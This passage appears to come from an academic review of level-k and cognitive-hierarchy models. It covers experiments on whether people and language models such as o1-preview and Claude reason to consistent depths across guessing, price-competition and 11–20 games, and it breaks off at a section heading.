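All of these results depend on a statistical rule that turns choices into levels. Cooper and colleagues designed an experiment in which a change of level can be seen directly in the choices. At the University of Valencia, 224 students played 20 two-player games without feedback. In every game, both players chose a multiple of 10 from 110 to 200, and each player had a payoff parameter of 20 or 80. The games came in five classes of four, with one game for each combination of the two players' parameters.

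One class is a price competition. The player with the lower price earns that price, and the other player earns either 20 or 80 percent of it. A level-1 player doesn't think about the rival's incentives, so only the player's own percentage matters. The player chooses 110 at 20 percent, because losing is costly, and 170 at 80 percent, because losing costs much less. A level-2 player expects the rival to reason this way and undercuts the rival's expected price by 10, or chooses 110 if that price is already the minimum. This is the best response whatever the player's own percentage, so only the rival's percentage matters.

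| Own percentage | Rival's percentage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 110 | 110 | 131 |
| 20 | 80 | 110 | 160 | 133 |
| 80 | 20 | 170 | 110 | 157 |
| 80 | 80 | 170 | 160 | 164 |

The pattern alternates at higher levels. A level-3 player responds only to their own percentage, a level-4 player only to the rival's, and so on. A player with a fixed level above 0 should therefore respond to only one of the two percentages.

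The same holds in two other classes of games. In the minimum-effort game, each player receives the lower of the two numbers minus a percentage of their own number. In the traveller's dilemma, both receive the lower number, but the player who chose it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty.

Cooper and colleagues call a student strongly consistent with level 1 in a class of games if both changes in the student's own parameter move the choice in the predicted direction and neither change in the rival's parameter moves it in the direction predicted for level 2. For strong consistency with level 2, the conditions are reversed. On average, 20 percent of students were strongly consistent with level 1 in a given class, and 2 percent were with level 2. Only one of the 224 students was strongly consistent with level 1 in all three classes, and no student was strongly consistent with level 2 in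 all three.

The test can't distinguish level 1 from level 3, so a student who alternates between them counts as consistent. But a single mistake is enough to fail. Suppose a level-1 player responds correctly to each change in their own parameter 90 percent of the time, and has a 20 percent chance of moving in the level-2 direction each time the rival's parameter changes. If these events are independent, the player has a 0.9² × 0.8² = 52 percent chance of passing in one class and a 14 percent chance of passing in all three, which is still far more than one student in 224.

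Without the condition on the rival's parameter, 56 percent of students were consistent with level 1 in a given class and 24 percent in all three. Many students therefore responded to their own incentives as level 1 predicts, but also responded to the rival's incentives.

Such a response need not mean that a student changed level. A step-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy expects a mix of step-0 and step-1 opponents. The player's own percentage matters against step-0 opponents and the rival's matters against step-1 opponents, so the player responds to both and fails the test without changing the number of steps. Cooper and colleagues therefore also needed statistical models, which can allow for both mistakes and mixed beliefs.

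### Noise, beliefs and other explanations

Estimating each student's level separately in every class would have made students look less consistent than they were. Cooper and colleagues calculate that even if each estimate were correct 90 percent of the time, 41 percent of consistent people would appear to change level at least once across the five classes.

They instead estimated what share of the population belongs to each of several types, without assigning individual students to a type. Some types have a fixed level of 0, 1 or 2. A pure-mixing player draws a new level at random for every game, while a semi-mixing player draws one for each class of games and keeps it for all four games in that class. Every player above level 0 can make mistakes, and a mistake is less likely the more it would reduce the player's payoff.

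The model classed 43 percent of the population as pure-mixing, 46 percent as semi-mixing and about 10 percent as fixed at level 1. Removing the mixing types made the fit much worse, and the model then needed much more noise to account for the choices. Removing the fixed types hardly changed the fit. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't explain the inconsistency.

In the online appendix to the published paper, Cooper and colleagues try many other versions of their model. The mixing types together make up more than 80 percent of the population in every version that includes both, so the finding that people change level between classes is robust. The pure-mixing share, those who also change level within a class, is much less certain. It falls from 43 to 28 percent when level-2 players expect a mixture of opponents, as in a cognitive hierarchy, and to 22 percent when the model estimates those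 beliefs from the data. It rises to 62 percent when the chances of drawing each level may differ between the first three classes and the last two. All three versions fit the data better than the original.

The researchers argue that beliefs should hardly vary between such similar games. This is convincing within a class, where students had all four payoff tables in front of them and could fill in their answers in any order, but it doesn't settle whether beliefs changed between classes.

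To check for confusion, Cooper and colleagues always put the 11–20 game and an auction last, when students were most likely to be tired. In both games, some choices earn less than another choice whatever the opponent does. When the student's own payoff parameter was 20, students avoided such choices 92 percent of the time in the 11–20 game and 98 percent of the time in the auction. This shows that they understood the payoffs and were still paying attention. But avoiding these choices doesn't require predicting what the opponent will do, so the check can't rule out confusion about the second or third step of reasoning.

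In a version of the model that allowed for learning and fatigue, no one's level fell over the session. About 11 percent of the population were classed as learners, whose level can only rise, and more than 80 percent were still classed as mixing types.

Players used higher levels more often in games where those levels paid more, as Alaoui and Penta's theory predicts. But when the model included these payoffs, about 95 percent of the population still belonged to a mixing type. The estimated chance that a mixing player used level 1 ranged from 44 to 81 percent across the five classes, so payoffs made some levels more likely but didn't determine a player's level.

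The pattern was similar for cognitive ability. After the games, students took a 15-question version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Among mixing players, those with higher scores used level 1 more often and level 0 less often. The estimated chance of being a mixing player was 94 percent for a student with a score near the bottom of the group and 87 percent for one near the top, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most scores were between 9 and 13, so the experiment provides little evidence about people of very different ability.

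The published paper's ambiguity-aversion model fits slightly worse than the model with random mixing. It is less flexible, since it has one parameter for ambiguity aversion instead of a separate probability for each level. But it explains why the mixing occurs, while the other model simply assumes it does.

### How a group can be stable when its members are not

Camerer and colleagues found that a single tau fits many games nearly as well as separate ones. That doesn't contradict these results, because players can trade levels without changing the average. Suppose Anne plays at level 1 and Bob at level 3 in a beauty contest, and they swap levels in the 11–20 game. Both games have one player at level 1 and one at level 3, so the average is 2 in each. An analyst who has seen the beauty contest can correctly predict that one of them will ask for 19 and the other for 17, but assuming each player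 keeps the same level will lead to the wrong prediction for both Anne and Bob.

In a large group, random changes of level can cancel out in the same way. In Cooper and colleagues' main model, a pure-mixing player uses level 0 with a probability of 29 percent, level 1 with 56 percent and level 2 with 15 percent. Such a player will therefore have the same level in two games only 42 percent of the time (0.29² + 0.56² + 0.15²), although the share of each level in a large group of these players hardly changes.

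Cooper and colleagues tested this with two models, one in which everyone has a fixed level and one that allows mixing. They fitted both to four classes of games and used them to predict the fifth, the price competition. When both players had a percentage of 80, the average price was 164.1. The fixed-level model predicted 163.0, and the mixing model predicted 164.7. In all four price competition games, both predictions were within 5 of the actual average. The fixed-level model was therefore about as good as the mixing model at predicting the group's average, even though it was wrong about how individuals behave.

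This works only if the mix of levels stays similar from game to game. It did in the undercutting games, but not in the Ohio guessing games, where the share of people at level 1 ranged from 37 to 71 percent. Researchers therefore need to check whether a group is stable across the games they are using, just as they do for individuals.

### How far the choice of test matters

Some earlier results do seem to show individuals who are stable across games. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, had 48 people play 12 games with three options per player. They estimated each person's type from nine of the games and used the other three to check it. They called a person stable if the probability of still being the same type was at least 15 percent, given their choices in those three games. By this criterion, 35 of the 48 were stable.

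The threshold is very low. Stahl and Wilson considered six types, five with limited sophistication and one with fully correct expectations. If an analyst gave all six equal probabilities at the start and learned nothing from the last three games, each type would have a probability of 16.7 percent and would pass. Georganas and colleagues used a much harder test, estimating types separately in two sets of games and counting only exact matches. Stahl and Wilson's stronger evidence is the fit across all 12 games, where many people matched one type with a probability above 90 percent. But these games all had the same format, so the result is closest to the one for the undercutting games.

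In a 2005 study by Chong, Camerer and Ho, people played 22 matrix games in a fixed order. Camerer later told Georganas and colleagues that a person's average level in the first 11 games explained 37 percent of the variation in their average level in the last 11. That is a correlation of about 0.61, even though levels rose over the session.

Averages over many games are far more stable than single choices, because random ups and downs partly cancel out. If the levels in any two games have the same correlation r, the correlation between two averages of n games each is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

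correlation between averages = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For 11 games and a correlation of 0.61 between the averages, r is only about 0.12. A person's level in one game would then explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in their level in another. The same data could therefore support both the claim that people have a lasting tendency to reason more or less deeply and the claim that a person's level in one game barely predicts their level in the next.

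Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data show the effect of averaging directly because each person played 16 guessing games, which let Georganas and colleagues vary how many they used for each estimate. The switch ratio was 0.55 with one game per estimate and fell close to the undercutting games' 0.29 with eight, which suggests that noise had hidden some real stability. Using two or three games per estimate did not help in the Ohio guessing games. The difference may come from the longer instructions and best-response test in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment.

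The choice of test can thus explain much of the disagreement about games of the same kind. It explains less about games of different kinds, because Georganas and colleagues found no correlation between their two families of games even though they based one estimate on four games and the other on six. However, De Sousa and colleagues found that people who played non-strategically in ten beauty contests were also more likely to do so in the 11–20 game. This suggests that a failure to think about opponents may carry over between games even if the exact number of reasoning steps does not.

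The students in both Ohio and Valencia also had to guess how other students would reason, and these guesses may have changed with the game. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) removed much of this uncertainty by having people play against computers they knew were fully rational. They found that people's levels were more stable across games than when the same people faced human opponents.

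## Experiments that change the opponent, the stakes or the effort

A person who takes one step of reasoning in one game and three in another may have reached their limit in the first game, or may have expected the opponent there not to reason far. To separate these explanations, experimenters keep the same person and change only the opponent, how much the game pays, or how hard it is to concentrate.

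### Opponents known to be fully rational

A player who knows that the opponent will reason to the equilibrium has no reason to stop early, so a low level of reasoning against such an opponent suggests that the player can't reason further. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2024) used computers as such opponents. Its 293 participants in Taiwan played two ring games, taking all four positions in each, and three two-person guessing games. Everyone played once against the computers and once against choices that other people had made earlier.

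In these guessing games, both players pick a whole number from 1 to 100. A player earns more the closer their number is to p times the opponent's, where p is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The equilibrium is for both to pick 1. The instructions described the computer as a rational player that knows its opponent is rational and knows that its opponent knows the computer is rational. The researchers didn't reveal the computer's choices or explain what an equilibrium is, because either might have taught people how to play.

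They also measured levels without assuming an anchor. With p = 1/2, picking 50 is always better than picking a higher number, because half of the opponent's number can't exceed 50. Anyone who picks more than 50 is at level 0. If the opponent avoids those numbers too, the same argument rules out everything above 25, and another round rules out everything above 13. A pick from 26 to 50 therefore counts as level 1 and a pick from 14 to 25 as level 2. The highest level is 4, and a person's level in the guessing games is their lowest across the three. This measure can overstate a person's level. Someone who picks 1 on a hunch that the opponent will pick 2 has taken only one step of reasoning, but the pick counts as level 4.

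The recorded choices came from people who had played against the computers, so this condition differs slightly from ordinary play between humans. A participant's choice could not affect anyone else's earnings in either condition, which removes fairness as a reason to avoid the equilibrium.

| | Against computers | Against recorded human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average level, ring games | 2.17 | 1.82 |
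| Average level, guessing games | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| People at level 4, ring games | 25% | 15% |
| People at level 4, guessing games | 30% | 16% |
| Same level in both families | 38.2% | 41.3% |
| Correlation between the families | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Switch ratio between the families | 0.30 | 0.37 |

In both families of games, people's average level was a little over a third of a step higher against the computers. In the ring games, 35 percent of people played at a higher level against the computers, 48 percent stayed at the same level and 17 percent played at a lower one. In the guessing games, the shares were 28, 57 and 15 percent. If people's level against the computers is their capacity, nobody should play at a lower level there, so the share who did gives a rough idea of the noise. If noise moves about as many people up as down, the change of opponent raised the level of roughly one person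 in six.

Some of these people had good reasons to play at a lower level against humans. In one of the ring games, the equilibrium action risked earning nothing in three of the four positions. In two of those three, a safer action earned the most against the recorded choices. Fifteen people at level 2 chose the safer action in exactly those two positions and the equilibrium action in the same positions of the other ring game, where it earned the most. Eleven of the fifteen reached level 3 or 4 against the computers. Their level against humans had been below their capacity because they had judged their opponents correctly.

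### Whether capacity carries over between games

Chen and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning ability may be a stable personal trait once beliefs are controlled. They base this on comparing the share of people with the same level in both families with the share expected by chance. In their simulations, people with unrelated levels would match 32.8 percent of the time against the computers and 40.3 percent of the time against the recorded choices. The actual share was 5 points above chance against the computers (p = 0.058) and 1 point above chance against the recorded choices (p = 0.768). The actual share was slightly lower against the computers, so it does not support the conclusion without the comparison with chance.

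This contrast depends on how chance is calculated. The simulated figures match those from drawing both levels from a single distribution that counts each person at the lower of their two levels. If ring levels are instead drawn from the ring results and guessing levels from the guessing results, chance agreement is 26.5 percent against the computers and 31.9 percent against the recorded choices. By this calculation, people kept their level more often than chance in both conditions, by 12 percentage points against the computers and 9 against the recorded choices, and most of the contrast disappears.

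Rankings provide better evidence that the opponent matters. In the first condition people played, the switch ratio was 0.32 against the computers and 0.53 against the recorded choices (p = 0.026 for the difference). However, people who faced the recorded choices after the computers had a ratio of only 0.27, so whatever made rankings stable lasted into the next condition. The instructions about rational opponents may have prompted people to eliminate bad options round by round and to keep doing so against the recorded choices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by giving people the same instructions before a game against humans.

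The correlation of 0.52 is high for two families of games this different, but it comes mostly from people at the highest levels. The next table groups people by their ring-game level and gives each group's average level in the guessing games.

| Level in ring games | Average guessing level, computers | Average guessing level, recorded choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.65 |
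| 3 | 2.12 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 2.84 |

Against the computers, 52 of the 74 people at level 4 in the ring games were also at level 4 in the guessing games. Of the 73 people at level 2 in the ring games, only 5 stayed there, while 39 dropped to level 1. Nobody was at level 3 in both. People seem to carry over the ability to work a game out to the end, more than a particular number of steps.

Two other measures of ability also went with higher levels when people faced the computers. Each additional correct answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test was associated with a level 0.30 higher in the ring games and 0.57 higher in the guessing games. People who planned ahead in a separate task that requires reasoning backwards from the last move had levels 0.57 higher in the ring games and 0.84 higher in the guessing games. Short-term memory made no detectable difference. The first two associations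 were somewhat weaker against the recorded choices, as one would expect if beliefs about other people make levels a noisier measure of ability.

Playing against computers can't explain the whole difference from the Ohio experiment, where levels in two families of games were unrelated. Even against recorded human choices, the switch ratio here was 0.37, compared with 1.10 in Ohio. The choice of games and how levels are measured must also matter. Neither guarantees a high correlation, though. Cerigioni and colleagues (2019) also used ring games and measured levels by elimination, but found a correlation of only 0.10 with levels in beauty contests.

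Two families are also a narrow basis for calling something a trait, particularly since both are dominance-solvable. In such games, eliminating bad options round by round eventually leaves each player with a single choice. A player who knows that the opponent is fully rational, and who can do the reasoning, can therefore predict exactly what the opponent will choose. In the 11–20 game, the equilibrium is a random mix of requests, so a player with the same information still couldn't predict the opponent's request. The method can't separate capacity from beliefs in a game like that, and nobody knows whether the people who solved the ring games would stand out in it too.

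People might also respond differently to a perfect opponent when the game is much harder. Chen and colleagues give the example of Go, where a player who thinks the computer is unbeatable may try less hard or move at random. Their design also doesn't measure how well people judge the reasoning of ordinary opponents, which is often how players earn money in these games.

### Limits of ability and limits of belief

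Jin (2021), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, used a ring game in which players choose one after another instead of all at once to test how often a low level reflects limited ability rather than beliefs about other players. About half of the players at levels 2 and 3 had reached the limit of their ability. The others could have reasoned further, but the experiment didn't establish how much further.

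Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) removed the opponent. Each person chose both numbers in a two-person version of the beauty contest and received both players' earnings. Beliefs about someone else's reasoning could not affect these choices, yet 69 percent failed to choose 0 for both players, the best answer. This is strong evidence that ability limits many people in that game. The approach doesn't work in every game, because a person who collects both payoffs should sometimes avoid the equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players earn more in total by cooperating, although each would gain by defecting.

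Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) explained the equilibrium strategy to their subjects. The subjects' levels of reasoning rose afterwards, so at least some of them had previously stopped at a lower level because they hadn't understood how the reasoning continued.

Two people with the same estimated level may therefore respond differently to a new opponent. If Anne and Bob both play at level 2 against a fellow student, but only Bob can reason at a higher level, Bob will probably move up against a game theorist and Anne will stay at level 2.

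### A change of opponent

*Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels* (Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman, 2012) varied the opponents in a beauty contest. Undergraduates played against each other, against graduate students from New York University's economics department, or against players who picked numbers at random. On average, they chose lower numbers against the graduate students than against each other, which corresponds to more steps of reasoning. The lower average doesn't show how many individuals responded, because it could reflect a small change by everyone or a large change by a few.

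The random opponents are useful for a different reason. The best response to them takes only one step of reasoning, even for a player who can take more. A player who chooses a number far from the level-1 guess can't be responding to the opponents' reasoning, because random opponents don't reason.

Alaoui and Penta tested their cost-benefit theory's prediction that people play at a lower level against opponents they consider less able. They recruited 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. Half were labeled "humanities" or "math and sciences" according to their degrees, and the other half were labeled "high" or "low" based on a test. Each student played a version of the 11–20 game against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. The bonus was 20 tokens, worth one euro, and two players who made the same request each got 10 extra tokens. The extra tokens make 11 the best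 response to 11, so the chain of reasoning no longer leads back to 20.

A further condition tested whether players consider what the opponent believes about them. Science students read that they would still play against a humanities student's number, but one picked in a game against another humanities student. A science student who expects humanities students to reason less deeply against each other should therefore play at a lower level than in a direct match.

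Choices moved in the predicted direction in both tests. Players reasoned at higher levels against opponents whose label suggested more ability, and they took into account who the opponent had been playing against. The evidence again comes from comparing distributions of choices, which shows how the group's choices shifted but not what share of players changed theirs.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had the same 72 students play a three-player beauty contest with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models (p = 0.004), or about 1.3 and 1.9 steps of reasoning from an anchor of 50.

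Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average. 38 percent chose a higher number, by 7 points on average, and the rest chose the same number. Much of the fall in the average came from guesses of 0, the equilibrium choice, which rose from 4 to 15 percent. Without the students who guessed 0 in either game, the difference was no longer significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.06).

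The order of the games weakens this result. The students all played several beauty contests against people before they played against the models, so some may have understood the game better by then. In one session, the three-player game with p = 2/3 against humans came first, which gave students the most opportunity to learn before playing the models. Without that session, the average difference shrinks to 4 points and could be due to chance (p-value = 0.15). Guesses of 0 still rise from 6 to 17 percent, but the evidence for this increase is also weaker (p-value = 0.066).

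Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, 6 referred to the models' ability to reason, but 4 expected the models to cooperate so that all three players would share the prize. Changing the opponent can therefore change a player's estimated level for reasons unrelated to depth of reasoning. The students' expectations were also wrong, since both models had picked 50, but guessing 0 still won because any number below 50 would have.

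### Higher stakes

In the same Barcelona experiment, Alaoui and Penta also raised the bonus in the 11–20 game without changing the rules or the opponents' labels. Players asked for lower amounts, which fits their prediction that people think further when another step of reasoning is worth more. Changing the opponent's label made less difference when the bonus was high, so the two effects are not additive.

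The result shows that stakes affect estimated levels, but people didn't necessarily think more, since a larger bonus also makes lower requests more attractive to someone who had already considered them. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* extends the theory by linking the number of reasoning steps to how long a player takes to decide, which would help to separate these explanations. If higher stakes lead people to make lower requests without taking longer, extra reasoning becomes a less likely explanation.

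### Less room to think

Making it harder to concentrate should have the opposite effect from raising the stakes, because each step of reasoning takes more effort. *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication* (Zhao, 2020) tested this with 111 people in San Diego. Before each two-person guessing game, they had 15 seconds to memorise either three or seven random letters. They then had 90 seconds to play, and earned nothing from that game if they couldn't recall the letters afterwards. Each person kept the same partner for 16 games but got no feedback, so they learned nothing about the partner from earlier games. In most games, players knew how many letters their partner had to remember. In the rest, they knew only that three and seven were equally likely.

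When the partner had seven letters to remember, increasing a player's own load from three letters to seven lowered the estimated level by about 0.8 on average. The level fell for 40 percent of people, stayed the same for half and rose for 11 percent. When the partner had only three letters, the same increase had no such effect, and the level fell for 21 percent of people but rose for 36 percent. Zhao suggests that some people may try harder when they know they are at a disadvantage.

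The partner's load had similarly uneven effects. When players had three letters, increasing the partner's load lowered the player's level in 24 percent of comparisons and raised it in 20 percent. When players had seven letters, their level fell in 16 percent of comparisons and rose in 43 percent, the reverse of what the theory predicts. People with low scores on an intelligence test accounted for most of these reversals.

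Differences between the games may explain part of this pattern. The ranges and targets changed between conditions, and the Ohio experiment showed how much the mix of levels can vary from one guessing game to another. In one of Zhao's games in which the player had seven letters and the partner three, 84 percent of choices were already at level 1, so levels had little room to fall when the partner's load increased in a different game. Each estimate also relied on a single choice, so many of the changes may be noise.

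Zhao's participants also played two games against a computer that always chose the equilibrium. With three letters to remember, 48 percent of their choices against the human partner were at a lower level than the participants reached against the computer, and fewer than 20 percent were at a higher one. With seven letters, about half were at the same level as against the computer. This fits the idea that capacity sets a ceiling, and that people often play below it when they have attention to spare but have less room to do so under strain.

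In *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication*, an earlier experiment with several kinds of games, Allred, Duffy and Smith (2014) also found that a heavier memory load doesn't always lower the level of strategic reasoning. The load made people worse at working out best responses, but they were aware of their disadvantage, which could change what they expected of others. The net effect depended on the game. An experiment that manipulates effort may therefore also change players' beliefs about their opponents, unless they have no reason to think those opponents have an advantage.

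### The predictable part of the variation

The table compares how individuals responded in the experiments that tracked them. Players are expected to reason at a higher level against computers, choose a lower number against language models, and reason at a lower level when they or their partner have more to remember. The shares for Zhao refer to pairs of choices by the same person.

| Experiment | Change | Moved as expected | Stayed the same | Moved the other way |
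|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ring games | recorded human choices → computers | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, guessing games | recorded human choices → computers | 28% | 57% | 15% |
| Barak and Costa-Gomes | humans → language models | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Zhao | own load rises, partner has seven letters | 40% | 50% | 11% |
| Zhao | own load rises, partner has three letters | 21% | 43% | 36% |
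| Zhao | partner's load rises, player has three letters | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| Zhao | partner's load rises, player has seven letters | 16% | 41% | 43% |

An analyst who knows that the opponent will seem more able, or that the stakes will rise, can predict the direction in which a group's average level will move. Predicting which individuals will move is much harder. At least half of the individuals responded as expected in only one row, and learning may have contributed there. The theory also allows for a player whose level doesn't change, because the player may already be at their limit or the change in opponent or stakes may be too small to justify another step. It therefore makes a definite prediction about a person only when the analyst already knows something about that person's capacity and beliefs.

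Fixing people's beliefs about their opponent moderately improves predictions from one game to another. A person's level in the ring games explained about 27 percent of the variation in guessing-game levels against the computers, compared with 18 percent against the recorded choices. Most of that predictive power came from people who had solved the ring games completely. For people who stopped after one or two steps, their ring-game level was a poor predictor of how many steps they would take in the guessing games, even when they knew exactly what kind of opponent they faced.

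## Language models in three guessing and request games

Most people in experiments choose only once in each game, so it is hard to tell whether a change in their level is real or a mistake. A language model can answer the same prompt a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers, so an analyst can check whether its answers differ more between games than within a single game.

### What counts as one player

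A hundred answers from one model all come from a single subject, whereas 100 people may each reason differently. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined this difference with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models. In a beauty contest with p = 2/3, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread across several levels of reasoning. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, only widened the spread around the same number. Mixing different models and settings raised the spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the human figure of 0.200.

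With 100 answers, an analyst can estimate a model's average level in one game quite precisely. If the answers have a standard deviation of about one step, their average has a standard error of about 0.1. But a study of six models has only six players to rank, however many answers each one gives.

It is also unclear whether different versions of a model should count as the same player. Teo ran compressed versions of the models, which store each of a model's internal numbers with fewer bits. The version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion of these numbers guessed about 0.9 at four bits each, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. The first guess is about ten steps down from 50, and the other two are less than one step down. Teo treats the guess of 0.9 as an artefact of compression, but an estimated level still describes a particular version of a model, run in a particular way.

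### Six models in three games

Kader and Lee tested three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Developers train reasoning models to write out extended reasoning before they answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, except GPT-4, which is older.

Each model gave 100 answers in every version of the beauty contest and the 11–20 game. In the guessing games, each of 100 runs covered all 16 of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games in order. The model received no feedback, but its earlier guesses from that run stayed in its context. Kader and Lee told the models to act as human decision makers and described their opponents as human too, so a model's answers may partly reflect predictions of how people play.

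Before each game, Kader and Lee asked the models about the rules and about best responses to given choices, repeating each question 25 times. All six models passed for the beauty contest. In the guessing games, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got the best responses wrong almost every time, so the researchers left them out. One question set a range of 200 to 600 and a target of 1.2, and asked for the best guess if the opponent guessed 500, which is 600. In the 11–20 game, some models at first struggled with the best response to 11, and the researchers added to the instructions an example that revealed the answer.

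The table shows their estimates of tau, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Player | Beauty contest, p = 2/3 | Guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 (4.00–4.77) | 2.84 (1.78–4.08) | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 (0.00–4.23) | 1.94 (1.29–2.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.70) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 (2.87–2.87) | 0.69 (0.00–1.43) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
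| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 (2.39–2.72) | 1.51 (0.68–2.51) | 1.00 (1.00–1.22) |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 (2.23–2.46) | no estimate | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 (0.79–0.91) | no estimate | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Human samples | 0.00 (0.00–1.09) | 1.78 (0.81–3.00) | 3.14 (2.17–3.65) |

Every model's tau changes across the games. The estimate for o1-preview falls from 4.42 in the beauty contest to 1.21 in the 11–20 game, and the intervals around these estimates are far apart, so random variation between answers can't explain the drop.

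The direction of the change is more regular. All six models have a lower tau in the 11–20 game than in the beauty contest, and the four that also have an estimate for the guessing games score between those two values there. This fits the restriction that Georganas and colleagues call consistent ordering of games. Results from any five of the models would have correctly predicted that the sixth also scores lower in the 11–20 game, but not by how much, since the drops range from 0.86 to 4.00. In the human samples, tau instead rises from 0.00 in the beauty contest to 3.14 in the 11–20 game.

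### Rankings that hold and rankings that reverse

In all three games, o1-preview has the highest tau. If the rankings were unrelated, the leader in the beauty contest would have about a 4 percent chance (1/4 × 1/6) of also ranking first among four models in the guessing games and among six in the 11–20 game.

The other models' rankings depend more on the game. Between the beauty contest and the guessing games, five of the six pairs of models keep their order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking swap. Between the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, eight pairs keep their order, four swap, and three tie at zero in the 11–20 game. But o1-preview is in five of the eight stable pairs. Without it, three pairs keep their order and four swap.

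Each of the four swaps involves one of the two Claude models, which both rank above GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in the beauty contest and below them in the 11–20 game. Someone choosing between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 for a strategic task would draw opposite conclusions from the two games.

The swaps involving Claude Sonnet 4 are less certain than its tau of 4.00 in the beauty contest suggests. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.00 to 4.23 because some random resamples of its 100 answers gave estimates near zero. The evidence is firmer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals don't overlap with those of GPT-4 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in either game. But in the guessing games, most of the models' intervals overlap, and only o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are clearly separated.

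People rank below every model in the beauty contest, third of five in the guessing games and above every model in the 11–20 game. Kader and Lee took the human choices from earlier studies by Nagel, Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and Arad and Rubinstein, which recruited different people and gave them different instructions. The change in rank therefore doesn't show that any person reasoned more deeply in one game than in another.

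The human tau of 0.00 in the beauty contest is also hard to believe. It would mean that nobody in Nagel's sample reasoned even one step, although many students guessed close to the level-1 or level-2 number. Kader and Lee note that players in this game are usually a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, with a few at the equilibrium. A single tau seems to describe such a mixture poorly, so the gap between people and models in this game may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

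### Changes within the beauty contest

A model's tau can change even within the same kind of game. Kader and Lee varied one feature of the beauty contest at a time, starting from a baseline with 11 players and a target of two-thirds of the average.

| Player | Baseline | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 | Two players | Number of players not stated | Median instead of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
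| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Human samples | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

Across the versions, o1-preview's tau ranges from 0.95 to 7.09, a wider range than across the three games in the previous table. It has the highest tau of the models in every version except p = 1/2, where Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher one. The other models' rankings change more. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks second among the models in the median version but fourth when the prompt doesn't state the number of players. Omitting the number of players also lowers GPT-4's tau from 2.39 to 0.83.

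With two players and p = 2/3, the lower number always wins. If the players choose 20 and 30, for example, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 20. A player who notices this can pick 0 without predicting the opponent's choice. The answers of o1-preview were almost entirely consistent with picking 0, so its high tau estimate of 7.09 probably reflects this shortcut, which the other models mostly missed, rather than seven steps of reasoning.

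The version with p = 4/3 should also be easy. The level-1 guess is 66.7, the level-2 guess is 88.9, and the level-3 guess reaches the maximum of 100. Yet five models have a tau of zero, and o1-preview reaches only 0.95. Kader and Lee suggest that the models have trouble when the guesses go up because they learned mostly from texts about versions in which the guesses go down.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. All six models had correctly answered the best-response question for p = 4/3, so they could take one step upward when they knew the others' choices. When they played ten rounds and saw the average after each one, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the equilibrium. People also score low when p is above 1. Their tau is 0.36 here, and Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt estimated zero for people who played with p = 1.3. The low estimates may come partly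 from the game itself, or from how tau measures play in it.

The worked examples in the prompts may also influence the models' guesses. In the baseline, the winning number in one example is 14, close to the level-3 guess of 14.8. With p = 1/2, the winning numbers in the examples are 10 and 25, and 25 is the level-1 guess. A model that relied on the examples could therefore seem to reason less deeply with p = 1/2 than in the baseline.

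### What tau measures in the 11–20 game

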